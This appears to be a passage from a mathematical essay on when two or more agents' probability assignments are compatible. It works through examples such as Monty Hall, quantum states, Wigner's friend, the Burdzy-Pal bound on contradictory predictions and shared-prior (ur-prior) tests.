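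But data can be relevant even when they leave a belief unchanged. Leifer and Spekkens give an example with three binary digits, and a staircase light is a physical version. It has a switch on each of two floors and is on when both switches are in the same position. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. Alice sees one switch and Bob sees the other, and each still gives "on" a probability of 1/2. Anyone who knew both positions would know whether the light was on.

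### One agent's data come from the other's

Now suppose that everything Bob knows about the boxes came to him from Alice. Once we know what Alice saw, her message adds nothing about where the prize is. Bob's posterior is therefore an average of the beliefs Alice might have, weighted by how probable he thinks each of her possible observations is:

P(Y | x₂) = Σ P(Y | x₁′) × P(x₁′ | x₂), with the sum running over everything Alice might have seen.

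Alice's actual observation x₁ has a positive weight in this average because x₁ and x₂ occurred together. So Bob again gives some probability to every box that Alice considers possible.

Suppose Alice opens c and sends Bob one word, "empty" or "prize", over a line that swaps the two words one time in ten. Box c is empty with probability 2/3, so Bob hears "empty" with probability 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.633. Of this, 0.6 comes from cases where c is empty. If he hears "empty", his posterior is about (0.474, 0.474, 0.053).

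If the line swaps the word and Bob hears "prize", the same calculation gives him probabilities of about (0.091, 0.091, 0.818). Alice is then certain that c is empty, while Bob thinks there is an 82% chance that it holds the prize, and neither has made a mistake. Second-hand data can make two agents' beliefs differ this much, but they cannot lead Bob to rule out a box that Alice still thinks possible. He would reach (0, 0, 1) only if he ignored the chance of a swap.

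A message can also be coarse without being noisy. If Alice sees a die land on 4 and tells Bob "even", her support is {4} and his is {2, 4, 6}. The result holds however Alice's data relate to the answer, whether she saw a cause of it, an effect of it or a trace somewhere else.

Here too, the only restriction is that Alice's support must lie inside Bob's. If it does, we can always write his distribution as an average of hers and some other distribution, if hers gets a small enough weight. Bob could have reached his distribution by learning only that Alice had seen one of two things. In practice, the check is most useful for testing a claim about sources. If a journalist has ruled out something that his only witness still considers possible, he must have another source or have misunderstood the witness.

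### Each agent has separate evidence

If Alice and Bob each point their own detector at the boxes, the position of the prize influences both sets of readings and nothing else connects them, so the readings are conditionally independent given Y. Any pair of beliefs that passes the test can still arise under this structure, because the earlier construction with likelihoods c_jQ_j(y)/P(y) has the same form and produces any two distributions whose supports intersect.

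Leifer and Spekkens use a different structure in their proof. Their two binary digits are independent beforehand, and the answer depends on both, as the light depends on its switches. This structure can also produce every intersecting pair.

Every pair of intersecting supports can also arise when both agents learn something about a single hidden fact that determines the answer. In one example, the hidden fact is the roll of a die. One agent learns whether the number is odd or even, and the other learns whether it is at most 3. If the die shows 1, their supports are {1, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3}. These share 1 and 3, but neither contains the other, so neither agent can have got all their information from the other.

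### The agents share some of their data

Two agents often share some data and have some of their own. Two doctors, for example, may read the same scan and then examine the patient separately. Let s be the shared data, and let x₁ and x₂ be the data that only Alice and only Bob have. Alice's posterior is P(Y | s, x₁) and Bob's is P(Y | s, x₂). Both come from conditioning P(Y | s) on more data, so both supports must lie inside the support of P(Y | s).

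Suppose Alice and Bob are in the room when somebody reliably announces that c is empty. Alice now holds (1/2, 1/2, 0) and Bob holds (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). They pass the test, but Bob cannot have taken the announcement into account, because he still gives c some probability.

If the private data are conditionally independent given Y and the shared data s, we can repeat the earlier construction with P(Y | s) as the prior. The agents can then reach any two intersecting distributions over the possibilities that s leaves open. The overlap in their data matters more when somebody combines the two beliefs, because it is easy to count the shared data twice.

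| How the data are connected | Pairs of beliefs that can arise | Could Alice hold (1/2, 1/2, 0) and Bob (0, 1/2, 1/2)? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's data are unconnected to the answer and to Alice's data | Alice's support lies inside Bob's, and Bob's beliefs equal the prior | No |
| Bob's data are a coarse or noisy copy of Alice's | Alice's support lies inside Bob's | No |
| The data are independent given the answer | Any pair with intersecting supports | Yes |
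| The data are independent beforehand and the answer depends on both | Any pair with intersecting supports | Yes |
| Both have the shared data s, and each has private data | Any pair with intersecting supports inside the support of P(Y given s) | Only if s leaves a, b and c all possible |

### Data that somebody selected

An observation can also depend on someone's choice of what to reveal. The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, a, b and c. A contestant chooses a. The host knows where the prize is and must open an empty door other than a. If b and c are both empty, he tosses a coin to decide which to open. He opens c.

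Alice is watching and knows the rule. If the prize is behind a, the host opens c with probability 1/2. If it is behind b, he has to open c, and if it is behind c, he cannot. Her likelihoods are therefore 1/2, 1 and 0. Multiplying by the prior gives 1/6, 1/3 and 0, which rescale to (1/3, 2/3, 0). Switching to b would double the contestant's chance of winning.

Bob was backstage and saw nothing of the game, but he had looked behind c beforehand and knows it is empty. He would have looked there wherever the prize was, so his likelihoods for a, b and c are 1, 1 and 0, and his posterior is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

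Both are right, as we can see by counting 3,000 games in which the contestant chooses a and the prize is behind each door 1,000 times. Door c is empty in 2,000 of them, and the prize is behind b in half of those. The host opens c in only 1,500 games, 500 with the prize behind a and all 1,000 with the prize behind b. The prize is therefore behind b in two thirds of the games where he opens c. Alice has learned everything Bob has, and also that the host opened c when he might have opened b.

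Unlike Bob, a spectator who sees the host open c but does not know his rule has to give some probability to each rule he might be following. If she is sure that he chose between b and c at random and happened not to reveal the prize, her likelihoods are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and she also reaches (1/2, 1/2, 0). If she gives even odds to a random host and one who knowingly avoids the prize, her likelihoods average to 1/2, 3/4 and 0, and she reaches (0.4, 0.6, 0). So even someone who claims to know only that the open door is empty is making an assumption about how it came to be open.

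More generally, suppose the host never reveals the prize, and opens c with probability q when the prize is behind a. The likelihoods of his opening c are then q, 1 and 0 for a prize behind a, b and c respectively, so once he opens c, the probability that the prize is behind b is 1/(1 + q). This is 1/2 if he opens c whenever he can (q = 1), and 1 if he opens c only when he has no choice (q = 0).

If q is above zero, Alice's and Bob's supports are both {a, b}, so the test doesn't reveal that they are relying on different rules. If q is zero, Alice rules out a, and if she is wrong about the rule, she may have ruled out the truth. Suppose the prize is behind a, and Bob has looked behind b this time. He holds (1/2, 0, 1/2) and Alice holds (0, 1, 0). They fail the test even though both accurately reported what they saw.

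Selection has the same effect on ordinary evidence. Suppose a treatment is as likely to work as not, and a trial gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't. After one positive trial, the probability that it works is 0.8. But if ten laboratories each ran a trial and a newspaper reports a positive result whenever there is at least one, the probability of such a report is almost 1 if the treatment works and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, if it doesn't. A reader who knows this should raise the probability that the treatment works only to about 0.53. Two readers of the same article could reasonably arrive at 0.8 and 0.53 if they have different beliefs about what would have been printed.

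### Seeing a value and setting it

Alice comes home, finds the heating on and wonders whether it is freezing outside. It freezes on 30% of days at this time of year. The heating is on with probability 0.9 if it is freezing and 0.2 if it is not. The 0.2 includes days when somebody switched it on by hand. Her posterior probability that it is freezing is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66.

Bob knows that the heating is on because he switched it on to test it. His probability of freezing weather stays at 0.3 because setting the switch cut the weather's usual influence on it, so its position is no evidence about the weather. This is the structure in which one agent's data are irrelevant. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal inference, writes P(Y | x) for the probability of Y after seeing that a variable has the value x, and P(Y | do(x)) for the probability of Y after setting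 it to x.

The difference between seeing and setting a variable also matters when the question is about an effect. Suppose Bob wants to know whether the room will be warm in an hour. Switching the heating on makes that more likely. If he instead finds it already on, he should be slightly less confident than if he had switched it on himself, because it also suggests cold weather, which makes the room harder to heat. Seeing and setting lead to the same probabilities if the variable is connected with the answer only by influencing it. Here they differ because the weather affects both the switch and the room.

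An agent who overlooks how the data reached them can end up contradicting another agent. Suppose Alice sees that the heating is on and is certain that it comes on only when it is freezing, so she gives freezing weather a probability of 1. Bob has checked a thermometer outside and knows that it is not freezing, so he gives it 0. Alice observed the heating correctly, but her likelihoods excluded the possibility that somebody had switched it on by hand.

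### Quantum states

Some of the same restrictions hold for quantum systems, where the support of a density matrix is a subspace of the space of possible states. Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin's criterion requires the agents' supports to share at least one direction. Leifer and Spekkens show that if one agent's data are a processed copy of the other's, the better-informed agent's support again lies inside that of the agent with the copy.

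The main difference from ordinary probability concerns pure states, the most precise descriptions that quantum theory permits. The support of a pure state is a single direction, so two different pure states have no direction in common, and agents who assign them are always incompatible. Suppose Alice is certain that a photon is vertically polarised, and Bob is certain that its polarisation is one degree from vertical. Alice gives it probability 1 of passing a vertical filter, and Bob gives it about 0.9997. Yet Alice rules out the horizontal direction and Bob rules out the direction at right angles to his own. Together these two directions span every polarisation the photon could have, so no state is consistent with both agents' beliefs.

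This is a very strict standard. Two pure states of this kind are not orthogonal, so no measurement is guaranteed to prove either agent wrong. If both agents allowed for a little random noise in all directions, the support of each agent's state would be the whole space, and the agents would meet the standard.

Caves and colleagues use this gap to question whether the criterion deserves its special status. They set out several rival criteria based on what the parties expect from measurements. One, post-Peierls compatibility, requires every measurement to have at least one outcome that all parties think possible. This is equivalent to having intersecting supports for ordinary probabilities but weaker for quantum states, and the two photon descriptions satisfy it. Their weakest criterion requires only that some measurement have such an outcome, and they prove that any finite set of quantum states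 meets it. Such a measurement could bring any parties to agree on a state afterwards, so Caves and colleagues conclude that Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin's criterion is in this sense neither necessary nor sufficient.

Leifer and Spekkens give the example of a coin that somebody flips again. It is a good counterexample to the claim that if two parties agree about a system's new state, both could have learned only true things about its old one. They also object to the strong consistency rule that Caves and colleagues rely on, because with infinitely many possibilities an agent often has to give zero probability to things that can happen.

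### A preparation and a later measurement

In one kind of quantum case, two agents can fail the criterion without any mistake. A source emits photons with either vertical or horizontal polarisation, each half the time. Alice sees that the source has produced a vertically polarised photon. Bob does not know what the source produced, but he then sees the photon pass through a filter at 45 degrees. Both are asked about the photon's state between the source and the filter.

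Alice assigns the vertical state. Bob starts from an even mixture of vertical and horizontal, conditions on the photon having passed a 45-degree filter, and assigns the 45-degree state. These are different pure states, so their assignments are incompatible by Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin's criterion. But a vertical photon passes a 45-degree filter half the time, so their data can easily occur together.

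The theorem does not apply here because it requires a joint state for the photon and both pieces of data. Leifer and Spekkens show that there is a joint state for the photon and the preparation, and another for the photon and the later result, but none for all three. Someone who knew both pieces of data would need a state that made the photon certain to pass a vertical filter and also certain to pass one at 45 degrees, and quantum theory has no such state. Yakir Aharonov and colleagues describe these cases with a pair of states, one for what happened before and one for after. Leifer and Spekkens find the same obstacle when one agent measures a photon directly and the other measures its entangled partner.

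The obstacle disappears if both measurements come before the state in question. Kurt Jacobs showed that when a system is measured twice in a row, and one agent knows the first result while the other knows the second, the states they assign to the system at the end must meet the criterion. Leifer and Spekkens add that any two states that meet it can arise in this way. One should therefore check whether the state in question lies between the two agents' data in time before treating a failure to meet the criterion as evidence of error. Classical systems don't need this check because the two agents' data always have a joint distribution, even when one agent has a record of where somebody put a ball and the other looked later at where it lay.

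### Wigner's friend

In the physicist Eugene Wigner's thought experiment, a friend inside a sealed laboratory measures a system that is equally likely to give 0 or 1, and a memory device records the result. Wigner stays outside and treats the laboratory as one large quantum system that nobody has measured. He assigns the system and the record a pure state, φ⁺, which is a superposition of "both 0" and "both 1". His friend has seen a definite result, and Wigner thought the two descriptions contradicted each other.

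Silva and colleagues argue that Wigner's and his friend's beliefs are compatible. They represent the friend's beliefs by an even mixture of "both 0" and "both 1". The support of this mixture contains every superposition of the two, including Wigner's state φ⁺, so the beliefs meet Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin's criterion for compatibility. They also compare predictions for a four-outcome measurement that Wigner could make on the whole laboratory. Wigner's probabilities are (1, 0, 0, 0) and his friend's are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so both consider the first outcome possible. The supports could fail to intersect if Wigner were wrong about the initial state. In one of their variations, this mistake makes him certain of the fourth outcome, which his friend considers impossible.

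However, the mixture describes someone who does not yet know the result. Once the friend has seen a 0, she would ordinarily assign the pure state "both 0", which is incompatible with φ⁺ because the two are different pure states. Her predictions for Wigner's measurement are still (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so the agents' predictions remain compatible although their states are not. The paper's main argument uses the mixture, so it does not resolve the conflict that begins when she looks. Silva and colleagues also consider only two agents and leave versions with more parties, which many physicists consider the harder problem, to later work.

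They attribute the difference entirely to data or experiences that the friend has and Wigner lacks, which is also hard to accept. The two agreed on every detail of the experiment beforehand, so the friend knows everything Wigner knows and more. If she had only conditioned on extra data, her support would lie inside his, which contains only φ⁺. But the mixture has a larger support than his state, and "both 0" lies outside his support. No extra data could take her from Wigner's state to either of these, because conditioning leaves a pure state unchanged. Wigner and his friend must differ about whether her measurement produced a definite result that his description ought to include, which was Wigner's original puzzle.

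## How far apart agents with one prior can be, and how often

Suppose Alice gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.95 and Bob gives it 0.05. These beliefs pass the support-intersection test, and if Alice and Bob have separate evidence, the causal structure doesn't rule the beliefs out either. But two people who started from the same prior should rarely disagree this much, and there is an exact limit on how often they can.

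### The limit

Take any yes-or-no question and let A be the event that the answer is yes. Let X and Y be the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to A once they have their data. Before the data arrive, nobody knows what X and Y will be, but the common prior fixes how probable each pair of values is. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, proved that for any d between 0 and 1/2,

P(|X − Y| ≥ 1 − d) ≤ 2d/(1 + d).

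This limit holds for any question and any relationship between the two agents' data. For a gap of at least 0.9, d is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. For a gap of at least 0.99, d is 0.01 and the limit is about 2%. No smaller limit would hold in every case.

### Why the data rarely coincide

The limit comes from a lemma about two pieces of data. Suppose Alice learned G, Bob learned H, and P(A | G) and P(A | H) differ by at least 1 − d. Then G and H both occur in at most a fraction d of the cases where at least one of them occurs.

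To prove this, let q₁ be the probability that only G occurs, q₂ the probability that both occur, and q₃ the probability that only H occurs. Suppose Alice assigns A the higher probability. The gap is widest if A is always true when only G occurs and always false when only H occurs. The gap is also linear in the probability of A given that both occur, so it is widest when that probability is either 0 or 1.

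- If A is false in all of them, Alice's probability is q₁/(q₁ + q₂) and Bob's is 0, so the gap is q₁/(q₁ + q₂).
- If A is true in all of them, Alice's probability is 1 and Bob's is q₂/(q₂ + q₃), so the gap is q₃/(q₂ + q₃).

Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 never lowers it, so neither gap can exceed (q₁ + q₃)/(q₁ + q₂ + q₃). Of the cases where at least one of G and H occurs, this is the proportion where only one does. If the gap is at least 1 − d, so is this proportion, and both occur in at most a proportion d of those cases.

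If Alice's evidence makes rain 95% probable and Bob's makes it 5% probable, then out of every 100 days on which at least one of them gets their evidence, we should expect both to get theirs on at most ten. When d is 0, one agent is certain of A and the other is certain that A is false, and the lemma implies that their data never occur together. For a yes-or-no question, this is the support-intersection test.

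The lemma gives the limit directly in simple cases. Since P(G or H) is P(G) + P(H) − P(G and H), we can rearrange it as

P(G and H) ≤ [d/(1 + d)] × [P(G) + P(H)].

Suppose each opinion Alice might hold is at least 1 − d away from at most one of Bob's, and vice versa. For each such distant pair, the probability that Alice and Bob hold those two opinions is at most d/(1 + d) times the sum of the probabilities of Alice's data and Bob's data. Over all distant pairs, the probabilities of Alice's data sum to at most 1, and so do those of Bob's, so the probability that their opinions differ by at least 1 − d is at most 2d/(1 + d). *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) gives this argument. It fails if one of Alice's opinions is far from several of Bob's, because the probability of her data is then counted more than once. Burdzy and Pal needed a long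 series of reductions to deal with that case.

### Eleven tickets

Jim Pitman found an example that reaches the limit. For a gap of 0.9, a hat holds eleven tickets: one red, one blue and nine white. Somebody draws a ticket, and A is the event that it is red or blue. Alice learns only whether the ticket is red, and Bob learns only whether it is blue.

Suppose a ticket is drawn at random from one red, one blue and nine white tickets. Alice learns only whether it is red, Bob learns only whether it is blue, and A is the claim that it is red or blue. If the ticket is red, Alice is certain of A. Bob knows only that it isn't blue, which leaves ten tickets, one of them red, so he gives A a probability of 0.1. If the ticket is blue, their positions are reversed. If it is white, both give A a probability of 0.1. They therefore differ by 0.9 whenever the ticket is red or blue, which has probability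 2/11, or about 18%. In general, for a gap of 1 − d, red and blue must each have probability d/(1 + d). With 99 white tickets instead of nine, the gap is 0.99 and its probability is 2/101.

The prior probability of A here is 2/11, but Burdzy and Pitman show that the same 18% can be reached for any prior between 18% and 82%. Wide gaps must be rarer when the prior is closer to 0 or 1. If both agents initially give A probability p, the average gap between them cannot exceed 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.01 this is 0.0198, so a gap of 0.9 or more can occur at most 0.0198/0.9 of the time, or about 2.2%.

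### The jump at one half

As d rises towards 1/2, the limit rises towards 2/3. At d = 1/2 it jumps to 1, because two agents can differ by exactly 1/2 every time. For example, if somebody tosses a fair coin and shows only Bob the result, Alice's probability for heads stays at 1/2 and Bob's goes to 0 or 1.

A gap of more than one half cannot occur every time. If it did, one agent would always be below 1/2 and the other above it, so Alice would be below 1/2 in exactly the cases where Bob was above. Taking those cases together, A would be true less than half the time according to Alice's probabilities and more than half the time according to Bob's. (If there were no such cases, Alice would always be above 1/2 and Bob always below, but their probabilities must both average to the prior.)

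### A shorter proof, and 0.95 against 0.05

Pitman had earlier proved a slightly weaker limit, 2d, in a few lines. His proof uses the fact that, under the common prior, A is true in at most a fraction d of the cases where Alice gives it a probability of d or less.

If the gap is at least 1 − d, one agent must be at d or below and the other at 1 − d or above. Suppose Alice is the low one. If A is true, she gave a low probability to something true, and the probability of this is at most d × P(X ≤ d). If A is false, Bob gave a high probability to something false, and the probability of this is at most d × P(Y ≥ 1 − d). Therefore

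P(X ≤ d and Y ≥ 1 − d) ≤ d × [P(X ≤ d) + P(Y ≥ 1 − d)].

The same inequality holds with Alice and Bob swapped, and adding the two inequalities bounds the probability of a wide gap in either direction. Because d is below 1/2, Alice's belief cannot be both at most d and at least 1 − d, so her two probabilities on the right-hand side add up to at most 1. The same is true of Bob's, so the total probability of a wide gap is at most 2d.

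For Alice at 0.95 and Bob at 0.05, Pitman's proof gives a lower limit than the exact theorem. The theorem's limit of 18% covers every gap of 0.9, including the gap between 1 and 0.1 in the ticket example. If we count only the cases where one agent is at 0.95 or above and the other is at 0.05 or below, repeating Pitman's argument with 0.05 in place of d gives a limit of 10%.

An example in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2024) shows that two agents can reach this 10%. The prior is 1/2, and each agent gets a signal that matches the truth 95% of the time. The agents split most often if their signals are never wrong together, in which case they split 5% + 5% = 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, they split 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. The paper's main theorem generalises the example. Given the true answer, the common prior restricts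 how often each agent holds each opinion, but not how the two agents' opinions are correlated.

The limit is lower if one agent's data include the other's, or if one agent has only a noisy copy of what the other saw. Burdzy and Pitman prove that a gap of at least 1 − d then has a probability of at most d. In the earlier example, the line swaps the word Alice sends Bob 10% of the time, and whenever it does, they differ by more than 0.8 about box c. The limit for a gap of at least 0.8 is 20%.

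The details of a case can make a wide gap much less probable than any of these limits. Alice and Bob each heard three beeps, at different boxes. The general limit on the probability of the resulting gap between them is about 0.8%, but the figure is only 0.05% if the detectors err independently.

### Which patterns of opinion can occur

The limit on wide gaps follows from a broader restriction on which joint patterns of opinions are feasible. A joint pattern is a list of possible pairs of opinions, with a probability for each pair. It is feasible if some common prior and some data would produce it.

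A single agent's opinions need only average to the prior. With a prior of 1/2, Alice's opinion could be 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. With two agents, it is not enough for each agent's opinions to average to the prior. In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2021) consider a pattern in which Alice's opinion is 1 and Bob's is 0 half the time, and the reverse holds the other half. Each agent's opinions average to 1/2, but the pattern is impossible because opposite certainties fail the support-intersection test.

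Some milder patterns of disagreement are also impossible. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one agent assigns A a probability of 1/5 exactly when the other assigns it 2/5. A would then have to be true in both one fifth and two fifths of the same cases. Bob's probability also cannot always be 1 minus Alice's, unless both are always 1/2.

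Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found a complete criterion for two agents in 1995. Both agents' opinions must average to P(A), and for every set B of opinions Alice might hold and every set C of opinions Bob might hold,

P(A and X in B) + P(A and Y in C) ≤ P(A) + P(X in B and Y in C).

We can work out the left-hand side from the pattern alone. For example, if Alice's opinion is 0.3 in 20% of cases, A is true in 30% of those, which is 6% of all cases. Every feasible pattern satisfies the inequality, because the left-hand side counts a case twice only if X is in B and Y is in C. The harder part of the theorem is the converse, that a pattern is feasible if it satisfies the inequality for every B and C. The pattern of opposite certainties violates the inequality when B and C each contain only the opinion 1, since the left-hand side is then 1/2 + 1/2 and the right-hand side is 1/2 + 0.

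Arieli and colleagues show that the criterion is equivalent to a condition about trade. Suppose a dealer who knows both agents' opinions buys and sells tickets that pay £1 if A is true, always at the price the agent he is trading with thinks fair. A pattern is infeasible exactly when some such trading scheme has a positive expected profit. Neither agent expects to gain or lose from these trades, so if the pattern is feasible, the dealer cannot expect a profit either. If the agents were certain of opposite answers, he could buy a ticket for nothing from the one who gave A probability 0 and sell it to the other for £1. The result extends to any number of agents if the dealer may also trade fractions of a ticket.

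With a prior of 1/2, Alice's and Bob's opinions can, surprisingly, be independent of each other and each spread evenly between 0 and 1. They can even be negatively correlated. Suppose Alice gets a signal that is right three times in four, and Bob learns the answer exactly when her signal is wrong. Alice's opinion is always 1/4 or 3/4. When it is 1/4, Bob's is 1/2 three quarters of the time and 1 otherwise, so it averages 5/8. When Alice's is 3/4, Bob's averages 3/8. The covariance between their opinions is −1/32, the lowest possible with this prior.

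### More than two agents

In a larger group, some pair is more likely to be far apart. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, proved that among n agents with a common prior, the probability that the widest gap is at least 1 − d cannot exceed

nd/(1 + d),

or 1 if that is smaller, again for d below 1/2. For two agents this is Burdzy and Pal's limit, which the paper proves in a different way. It also gives the largest possible average for the widest gap, from earlier work by the same two mathematicians.

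| Number of agents | Highest probability of a gap of at least 0.9 | Highest average for the widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.89 |
| 11 | 100% | 0.90 |

Among eleven agents with one prior, there can therefore be two whose probabilities for A differ by 0.9 in every case. Suppose the agents sit in a ring and there are 22 equally likely cases, eleven where A is true and eleven where it is false. Each agent learns the answer for certain in one true case and one false case, and these cases are different for each agent. In the other twenty cases, the agent gets a signal that is right in eighteen and wrong in the two where the next agent in the ring knows the answer. So in every case, one agent is certain of the truth and a neighbour is 90% confident of the opposite. A wide gap between the two most opposed members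 of a large group should not be surprising.

The widest gap depends on only two members of the group. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) measures the spread of the whole group by the variance of its members' probabilities. For an even number of agents with prior p, the average variance is at most p(1 − p)/4. It reaches this maximum when half the agents know the answer and the other half have no information. With ten agents and a prior of 1/2, five would stay at 1/2 and the other five would all be at 0 or all be at 1. Two confident and opposed camps would have a larger variance in any single case, but the group cannot split this way every time, because one camp would always be badly wrong and agents with an accurate prior cannot be badly wrong that often.

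With an odd number of agents, p(1 − p)/4 is still an upper limit, but the exact maximum is not known. Telling each agent either the answer or nothing is not always best. With three agents and a prior of 1/2, this approach gives an average variance of at most 1/18 (about 0.056), but Arieli and Babichenko reach about 0.058 by telling one agent the answer and giving the other two signals that are each right two times in three and never both wrong.

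### What one wide gap can show

All these limits concern how often something happens over many cases, according to the common prior. A single wide gap therefore does not refute a common prior, however low the limit. Arieli and Babichenko cite a 2021 result by Molavi that any one set of opinions in a population could have come from Bayesian agents. (Opposite certainties remain an exception.)

A wide gap can still be evidence against a common prior. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that Alice and Bob have a common prior, and then finds them 0.9 apart. If the probability of such a gap is about 18% with a common prior and 50% without one, the odds in favour of a common prior fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. The observer should then be about 77% sure. The evidence is weaker if the observer picked the question because Alice and Bob disagreed about it, since two agents with a common prior could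 be 0.9 apart on about 180 of a thousand questions.

The limits are more useful when the same agents answer many questions, as copies of an AI system can. Suppose Alice and Bob answer 200 questions and are at least 0.9 apart on 60 of them. If they share a prior, the expected number of such gaps is at most about 36. If the questions are also independent, 60 is more than four standard deviations above that maximum, so something is probably wrong.

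Agents who disagree more often than the limits allow may still have the same prior, because the limits assume that the common prior is right about how often each kind of data occurs. Suppose Alice and Bob both believe that their instruments are right 95% of the time, but the instruments are right only 70% of the time and err independently. If both start from 1/2 and update correctly after one reading each, one will be at 0.95 and the other at 0.05 on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of questions, although the limit is 10%. Comparing their opinions with the correct answers will reveal the error in the prior, because only 70% of the things they call 95% probable will be true.

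## Checking three or more agents together

Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob, and all three start from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Alice opens box c, Bob opens a and Carol opens b, and each reports that the box is empty. Their beliefs become (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). Every pair passes the support-intersection test, because Alice and Bob both allow b, Bob and Carol both allow c, and Alice and Carol both allow a. But there is no box that all three allow, so at least one of them has ruled out the box with the prize.

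### One possibility for everyone

For n agents, the test is whether at least one possibility has positive probability for all of them. Brun and colleagues stated their criterion for any number of observers, and the two-agent proof carries over. Someone who knew all the data would have a support inside every agent's support, so the supports must have something in common. For the converse, let each agent again receive data x_j with likelihood c_jQ_j(y)/P(y), independently of the others once y is fixed. Then

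P(x₁, …, x_n) = c₁ × … × c_n × Σ Q₁(y) × … × Q_n(y) / P(y)ⁿ⁻¹,

with the sum running over all y. This is positive exactly when some y has positive probability for everyone.

Checking smaller groups is not enough in general. If n agents each find a different one of n boxes empty, any n − 1 of them still have a box they all consider possible, but all n together do not. Checking pairs is enough on a yes-or-no question, where beliefs are incompatible only if one agent is certain of yes and another is certain of no. It is also enough when each agent's support is an unbroken range, such as the years in which someone might have painted a picture. If every two ranges overlap, the latest starting year lies in all of them.

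When a group fails, the agents' reliability can suggest who is wrong. Suppose Alice, who opened c, overlooks a prize 4% of the time, and Bob and Carol each overlook one 1% of the time. The probability that all three report an empty box is then 0.01 if the prize is in a or b and 0.04 if it is in c. The posterior is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), so Alice probably overlooked the prize.

A more detailed question may also expose the clash. In the die example from Caves and colleagues, 2 and 5 are the only top numbers that the first two onlookers both allow. The third claims to see a 5 on the south face, which rules out both. He still shares 1 and 6 with the first onlooker and 3 and 4 with the second, but no number is possible for all three. If we ask about the position of the whole die, he contradicts the first onlooker, who saw a 4 on the north face. Opposite faces add up to seven, so the south face would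 have to be 3. No such question would reveal a conflict between any two of Alice, Bob and Carol, since any two of their reports could be true together.

### Beliefs that come only from ruling things out

The support test doesn't use the probabilities the agents assign to the remaining possibilities. Those probabilities can show whether the agents might have started with the same prior.

*Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (Biesel, McSwiggen et al., 2025) studies how to tell whether people disagree because they have different information or because they interpret information differently. In its model, evidence only rules out possibilities, so an agent's beliefs are its starting distribution, restricted to the remaining possibilities and rescaled to sum to 1. An ur-prior is a single starting distribution that yields every agent's beliefs in this way. For Alice, Bob and Carol, (1/3,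 1/3, 1/3) is an ur-prior.

Rescaling preserves ratios, so two agents who share an ur-prior must give the same relative odds to the possibilities that neither has ruled out. Biesel and colleagues call agents who meet this condition pairwise compatible. Saying that they "agree in pairs" avoids confusion with intersecting supports.

For two agents, this condition is also sufficient. *Sheaves of Probability* (Biesel, 2024) gives an example in which one agent assigns a, b and c probabilities of 75%, 10% and 15%, and another assigns b, c and d probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Both put the odds of b to c at 2 to 3, so halving the second agent's numbers makes them match the first agent's for b and c. The combined weights for a, b, c and d are then 75, 10, 15 and 25, which rescale to an ur-prior of 60%, 8%, 12% and 20%.

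The beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) pass the support test but have no ur-prior. Neither agent has ruled out either hypothesis, so an ur-prior would have to equal both distributions at once.

Yet these agents may have had a common prior. Alice and Bob would reach these beliefs if they both started from (1/2, 1/2) and got opposite readings from separate instruments, each right nine times in ten. Each reading changes the odds between the two hypotheses without ruling either out, and restricting a distribution to a subset of the two hypotheses cannot do that.

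The difficulty disappears if we treat each combination of a hypothesis and two readings as a separate possibility. Alice's reading rules out every combination in which her instrument gave the other reading, and Bob's does the same for his. Two combinations remain possible for both of them, one for each hypothesis. Each has a prior probability of 1/2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, so Alice and Bob agree that the odds between them are even. The common prior over hypotheses and readings is therefore an ur-prior.

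The same is true of the Monty Hall problem. Alice, who watched the host, holds (1/3, 2/3, 0), and Bob, who looked behind c, holds (1/2, 1/2, 0). They have an ur-prior over the doors and the host's choices together, but not over the doors alone. The lack of an ur-prior is therefore evidence that agents started with different priors only if the possibilities are detailed enough that the data can only rule some of them out.

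### Three agents and a metal

With three agents, agreement between every pair no longer guarantees an ur-prior. In the main example from Biesel and colleagues, three agents try to identify a metal. Agent 1 knows it is grey, agent 2 knows it tarnishes, and agent 3 knows it is precious. Their probabilities are below, with a dash for each metal an agent has ruled out.

| | Gold | Platinum | Aluminium | Bismuth | Iron | Copper |
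|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 0.2 | 0.5 | – | 0.3 | – |
| Agent 2 | – | – | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.2 | – | – |

Any two of these agents have only one metal in common, so they have no odds to disagree about. But agent 1 thinks iron is 1.5 times as probable as platinum, agent 2 thinks bismuth is 1.5 times as probable as iron, and agent 3 thinks platinum is 1.5 times as probable as bismuth. An ur-prior would have to match all three ratios, which would make platinum 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 times as probable as itself. This is impossible, because the ratios around a loop multiply to 1 under any single distribution.

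The conflict also shows in the bets the agents would accept. Agent 1 would accept a bet that wins £1 if the metal is iron and loses £1 if it is platinum. Agent 2 would accept one that wins £1 on bismuth and loses £1 on iron, and agent 3 one that wins £1 on platinum and loses £1 on bismuth. Each expects to gain 10p, but their combined gain is zero whatever the metal is.

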